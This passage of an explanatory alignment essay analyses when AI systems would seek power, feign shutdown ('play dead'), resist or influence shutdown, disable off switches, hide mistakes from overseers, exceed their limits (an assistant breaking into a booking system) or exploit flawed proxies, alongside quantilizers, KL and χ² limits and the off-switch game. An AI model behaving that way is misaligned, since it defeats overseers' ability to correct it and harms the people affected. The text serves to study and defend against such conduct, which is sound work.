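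These difficulties mostly disappear when a system could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power serves almost any goal better than a position with little influence does, and near-absolute power is almost as useful. Whether a system tries to take power depends on its chance of success. Suppose it expects a value of 0.6 if it cooperates, 1 if it takes control, and 0 if it tries and fails. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. A weak system and a strong one with the same goal can therefore behave differently, and tests on the weak one would show only cooperation.

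Tarsney says that the values of real AI systems could turn out to be benign or to disincline them to seek power, and does not argue that their goals will be random. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other. A misaligned system and its designer may well be in this position.

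### Whether acceptance of shutdown survives small changes

A developer whose system already accepts shutdown needs to know whether it will still do so after deployment, but may not need to know how common such systems are. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study the first question for two kinds of systems in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*.

The first kind nearly maximises a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". A system plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can escape. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and a system that used to shut down may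 then never do so. In the courtyard, for example, a robot might park in a charging bay that looks like the one where it switches off, but that it can leave.

The second kind of system is a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose behaviour changes only gradually as its input changes. For these systems, Gunter and colleagues bound how quickly the probability of not shutting down can rise as inputs move away from those used in testing. This result requires no assumption about the system's goal, and so none about K.

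The first result requires the developer to know r̂, which need not be the intended goal. It covers even a badly wrong goal if that goal favours shutdown, for instance because it puts little weight on later rewards. But if the system has learned a goal other than r̂ that fits the training data equally well, the developer will apply the theorem to the wrong reward function. A system also counts as safe under the theorem if it resists shutdown for a while, or influences the decision whether to shut it down, as long as it eventually shuts down.

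## How limits on optimisation and human correction reduce the accuracy needed

Whether a goal belongs to the catastrophic set C(r*) depends partly on how hard the system pursues it and on whether people can correct the system. Suppose a training procedure produces the railway goal that ranks a crash highest 5% of the time and the right goal otherwise, and that any value below 0.5 is catastrophic. With optimising power k = 10, a system with the wrong goal achieves a value of 0.87, so the procedure never leads to catastrophe. With k = 100, the same system achieves 0.01, and the procedure leads to catastrophe 5% of the time. Now suppose an operator can halt the trains in time to prevent 95% of crashes, and halted trains are worth 0.6. The value at k = 100 then rises to about 0.57, and the goal is no longer in the catastrophic set, although K is the same in all three cases.

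### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a simple way to limit how hard a system pursues its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a system that maximises stock market winnings may cause a crash if its goal leaves crashes out. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the actions people would take, ranks these by r̂, and picks at random from the top share q. With q = 0.01, it takes a random action from the best 1%. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions in D.

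Keeping only the top share q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to put into r̂. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base behaviour.

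Suppose people would be equally likely to choose any of a million trading plans, whose profits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The most profitable plan also crashes the market, which costs 10,000, but r̂ includes only profit.

| Share q | Expected profit | Probability of a crash | Expected profit minus crash cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.99 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 100,000 | 94.9 |
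| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 98.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 89.95 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 1 | −9,900 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gets nearly all the profit with little of the danger. The best q here is about 0.014, and it would be about 0.14 if a crash cost 100 times as much. The designer needs to know the base behaviour's average harm to choose q well, but not which plans are harmful.

The bound holds for every r̂, even −r*, so it holds whatever K is. If the base behaviour leads to disaster with probability p, the quantilizer does so with probability at most p/q. With q = 0.01, a base that leads to disaster at most once in 10,000 times is enough to keep this probability to at most 1%. Alignment skill determines how useful the system is, since a quantilizer with an arbitrary goal does no better on average than the base. Cross and colleagues recommend such designs for systems whose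 goals nobody can fully check.

The guarantee covers harm but not lost benefits. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100, so the average effect is zero. If r̂ ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 100 every time. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee of any strategy if there is a limit to how much benefit r̂ can omit. If there is no limit to either the benefit or the harm it can omit, only imitation has a guarantee.

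Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations for each. The quantilizers imitated the demonstrations that scored highest on a flawed proxy, such as how far a walking robot leaned forward. In all three tasks, they beat systems that maximised the proxy. One quantilizer, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation in the walking task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory guaranteed good results.

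Repeated decisions weaken the bound. A system that picks from the top half at each of 20 steps can make one particular sequence of actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Ranking whole sequences and picking from the top half of those restores the factor of 2, but the designer then needs a base distribution over complete plans. The bound also requires the system to be a quantilizer, so it does not apply if training produces a network that internally maximises some other goal.

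### Finding the right amount of pressure

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result that they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent that balances its goal against staying close to a safe starting point. The starting point, P₀, picks at random among the uninformed policies that achieve contemporary value. The agent chooses the distribution P over policies that maximises

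k × (expected r̂) − KL(P ‖ P₀).

Here k is the optimisation pressure. The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P. The best P follows the same formula as in the railway example.

The theorem states that, however few bits of information about r* the designer can supply, some r̂ and some k above zero give more value than the starting point. It requires only that some of the starting policies might really be better than others. In the proof, r̂ is a faint copy of r* buried in noise:

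r̂ = η r* + noise.

We can make the information as small as we like by reducing η. The noise isn't biased towards bad policies, so a little optimisation pressure helps on average. The initial rate of improvement is η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. The average value starts at 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so with η = 0.1 the average value at first rises by 0.025 per unit of pressure.

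This result does not specify what k should be. It guarantees only that a suitable r̂ exists, and the r̂ that a real project produces may differ. With η = −0.1, for instance, value falls as soon as there is any pressure. The theorem also does not show that too much pressure does harm. In the two-policy example, if the noise has a variance of 1 for each policy, more pressure always helps a little, and value approaches 0.53. The prediction of eventual catastrophe comes from Marklund and colleagues' separate bound on information, which relies on much stronger assumptions.

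Developers therefore have to find the peak by experiment. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton began this line of work in 2022, when they found that true reward first rises and then falls as a language model moves away from its starting point. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in models that write medical and scientific answers. The reward was a cheap AI judge's score for each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded answers to separate test questions.

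On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other rose. Dropping about half the criteria at random at each step reduced the fall on the science questions to 16.4 points, so it slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it.

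Stopping at step 240 would have avoided the decline, but only the stronger judge's scores show when to stop. The peak may also come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions, and the model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the reward rose. The recorded KL divergence never exceeded 0.008 during those steps. If that figure were for whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points, so the figure is probably an average per token. Some of the fall may also be sampling noise. A KL limit from one project may therefore mean something quite different in another.

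Performance can also follow patterns other than a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong everywhere but never leads to a decline. Under other conditions, performance can fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The location of the errors matters most. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that ranks just the top 10% of answers correctly can do nearly as well as the true reward at moderate optimisation pressure, even if it misgrades everything else. A proxy that is wrong about the top answers may look fine at low pressure but fail badly as pressure increases.

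Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to giving a rule for how much pressure to apply. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy has a KL budget B and learns from M comparisons between answers. Its average gain over the starting model is then at most

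σ √( 2 × the smaller of B and ln(1 + 2pM) ),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every comparison were relevant, 1,000 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million would allow 5.4σ. The useful KL budget grows only from 7.6 to 14.5. A larger budget cannot raise this ceiling and gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

Tests of the rule used proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards. Formulas of this type accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in performance. The rule estimates how much a given amount of data can help, but it does not bound the harm from a rare error that the data missed.

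### When a small divergence allows a large error

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point on average, but the model may still give rare, extreme answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true value plus an error and examines how quickly large errors become rare in the starting model's answers. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an average score as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

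A policy can raise its average score by giving an extreme answer on rare occasions. To add about 10 to the average, it can score t with probability 10/t. The next table compares a heavy tail, where the starting model scores above t with probability 1/t², with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| Extreme score t | How often the new policy reaches it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
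|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for a given gain keeps falling as the answers become rarer and more extreme, whereas with a light tail it stays about the same.

The policy may then be no better than the starting model in true value, because it has barely changed apart from a few answers with enormous errors. A system that performs at its starting level has not fallen below baseline value, so it does not belong to C(r*), although Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic. Their theorem is more worrying when applied to harm. If the harm from the starting model's possible actions has a heavy tail, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from that model can have enormous expected harm.

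Quantilizers don't have this problem, because they limit the change in each action's probability. In the trading example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, and crashes the market once in 10,000 times. Another policy with the same KL divergence could crash it 38% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if errors have a light tail and are independent of true value, which itself has a light tail but no upper limit. In the two reward models they examined, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for extreme inputs to the larger model found only modest scores, on text so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required 13 units of KL for a gain of about 0.02. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they expect that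 future rewards could have heavier tails. Putting an upper limit on the reward rules out extreme scores, but not ordinary mistakes below the limit.

*Correlated Proxies* suggests a stricter measure of change. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average, over the new policy's behaviour, of the new probability divided by the old one, minus 1. Raising a one-in-a-million action to 1% costs about 0.08 in KL but about 100 in χ². If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, the paper proves that

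true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ).

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. If ρ is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.63 when χ² is 1, but the bound allows a loss of up to 0.34 when χ² is 9. The bound guarantees nothing if the new policy does something the base policy never does, because χ² is then infinite.

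The paper compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only their choices within each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose levels gradually moved far outside the healthy range.

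The researchers tried both methods on five tasks and measured true reward. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and a policy that maximised it had self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a limit | KL limit on choices | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
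| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

For the chatbot, which gives one answer per prompt, limiting choices and limiting states are equivalent. The results show that a suitable limit can turn a harmful proxy into a useful one. However, the table reports the best penalty weight for each method, found by measuring true reward. A designer who cannot measure true reward has to guess the weight. The theorem provides a recommended weight, but it depends on ρ, which the designer also has to estimate.

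### The off-switch game

Human correction can reduce the need for an accurate goal in another way, provided that the system accepts it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell model this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, u, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person knows u and allows the action only when u is positive, then

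E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0).

The left side is the expected value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to u being 1 and 20% to u being −3. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 0.8, because the person blocks the action when it would do harm. A robot with the same goal as the person therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

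The robot has an incentive to wait only because it is uncertain about u. If it is certain that u is 1, it values both options at 1, and any small loss from waiting is enough to make it act, even if u is really −3. A system that is confident in a wrong r̂ therefore expects to gain nothing from letting anyone overrule it.

Human mistakes make deference less attractive too. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, the uncertain robot does better to defer only when e is below 43%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good defers only when e is below about 3%. So the more confident a system is, the more reliable its overseer must be to give it the same incentive to defer, even if its confidence is unjustified.

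Sven Neth raises two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, an agent may not value learning. The inequality assumes that the agent maximises expected value, but some risk-averse decision rules can favour turning down free information. Second, an agent that does value learning may not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences by deferring. For example, if it thinks the person would press the switch out of panic, it may expect to learn little from their pressing it.

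The game therefore changes the goal the designer has to implement, r̂, from "spare the flowers" to something like "do what this person wants, and treat their decisions as evidence about it". Inverse reward design gives an agent this kind of uncertainty about what the person wants, but training still has to instil the goal.

### Non-obstruction as a condition on K

Turner's essay *Non-Obstruction* (2020) describes a goal for designers that does not require the system to be uncertain. Let S be a set of goals that people might have. For each goal g in S, compare how well people would achieve g if they switched the system on with how well they would achieve it if they left it off. In both cases they act on g as best they can, which includes trying to correct the system. The system is non-obstructive if

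V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off) for every g in S.

Suppose that people who carry parcels across the courtyard themselves achieve a value of 5. Two robots both start out along the shortest route, but only one accepts new instructions:

| | Careful designer, who wants the flowers spared | Hurried designer, who wants only speed |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 5 | 5 |
| Robot that ignores instructions | 4 | 9 |
| Robot that accepts instructions | 7.29 | 9 |

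The careful designer stops the second robot before it enters the flower bed and sends it along the path, which takes one extra step. That robot is non-obstructive for both goals, even though it starts with the wrong goal for the careful designer.

To turn this into a condition on alignment skill, let N(S) be the set of implemented goals that make a system non-obstructive for S. Here r̂ has to describe how the system responds to correction as well as what it does when nobody intervenes. The condition is

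K(N(S) | r*) ≥ 1 − δ for every r* in S.

The earlier definition of catastrophe uses V_g(off) as its baseline value. A system with a goal in N(S) therefore never lowers value below this baseline for any designer whose r* is in S. If the catastrophe threshold is below the baseline, then K(C(r*) | r*) ≤ δ.

Because N(S) is the same set for every designer, a procedure could satisfy the condition even if it gave everybody the same distribution of goals, and so had no alignment skill in the sense of matching r̂ to r*. This doesn't contradict the lower bound on information, which applies to a goal fixed in advance, because here people supply much of the information later through their corrections.

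The set S in this condition cannot contain every goal, because someone who wants the system to stay off will always do worse when it is on. Designers therefore have to decide which goals to include, and the condition does not protect people with other goals. A system that leaves one person free to pursue a harmful goal may also obstruct that person's victims.

The condition still requires K to put nearly all its probability on goals that would lead a system to accept correction. If wrong goals tend to give the system reason to gain control, they also tend to give it reason to disable the off switch, so correction fails for the goals that most need it.

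Even a system that accepts correction can do damage before anyone notices a problem. Suppose K gives a 5% chance of a goal that would cause a disaster after 30 steps, and overseers have a 10% chance of noticing the problem at each step. The chance that they miss it at all 30 steps is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the overall risk falls from 5% to about 0.2%. If the disaster takes only one step, the risk falls only to 4.5%. This calculation treats each check as independent, but a system that hides its mistakes may get past all of them.

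### Learning preferences during deployment

Correction is more useful if the system learns from it. Marklund and colleagues discuss three ways an agent could keep updating its goal after deployment. In the courtyard, the designer might scold the robot for crushing a flower, the robot might ask before it enters the flower bed, or it might see a new fence and infer that people want it to keep out. The designer then needs to provide information only about situations that come up, like the traveller whose assistant can phone from the restaurant. Marklund and colleagues do not prove that this prevents catastrophe, and they leave it to future work to find the conditions under which it would.

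Experiments that update rewards during training suggest that the updates must be frequent. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a proxy reward model to match an expert model's judgements while a language model trained on the proxy. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but when the proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the language model over-optimised it again within 200 steps every time. Proxies that also learned from the expert's written feedback were more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less.

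How often a system must learn depends on how hard it optimises between updates. A system that optimises twice as fast may need feedback twice as often, and feedback that arrives after an irreversible mistake is too late. Continued learning also gives a system more chances to influence its teachers. The assistant that broke into a restaurant's booking system got a thumbs up, and an agent that kept learning from such approval would become more likely to break in again.

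### The usefulness lost

Most limits on optimisation sacrifice the least performance when people already do the task fairly well. The trading quantilizer gives up only half a percent of the profit because good plans are common in the base distribution. Suppose instead that a designer wants to cure a disease, and people would find a cure once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer is likely to find one only if q is around one in a trillion, but the bound then limits expected harm only to a trillion times that of the base behaviour. The guarantee is therefore weakest for superhuman achievements, which are a main reason for building very capable systems.

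The loss varied widely across the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*. In the insulin task, training with the χ² limit achieved about 86% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic task, it achieved about 11%. A better proxy or base policy could reduce the shortfall, but both require more knowledge of what people want.

Waiting for approval also takes time and attention. In the off-switch game, letting the person decide gains 0.6 for the robot that is 80% sure and only 0.03 for the one that is 99% sure. If the time and attention spent on each request are valued at 0.05, only the first robot should ask. A system that follows this rule can work quickly on routine tasks and ask only about doubtful ones, but only if its confidence is accurate. If it is confident in a wrong goal, it will skip the questions that would have revealed the mistake.
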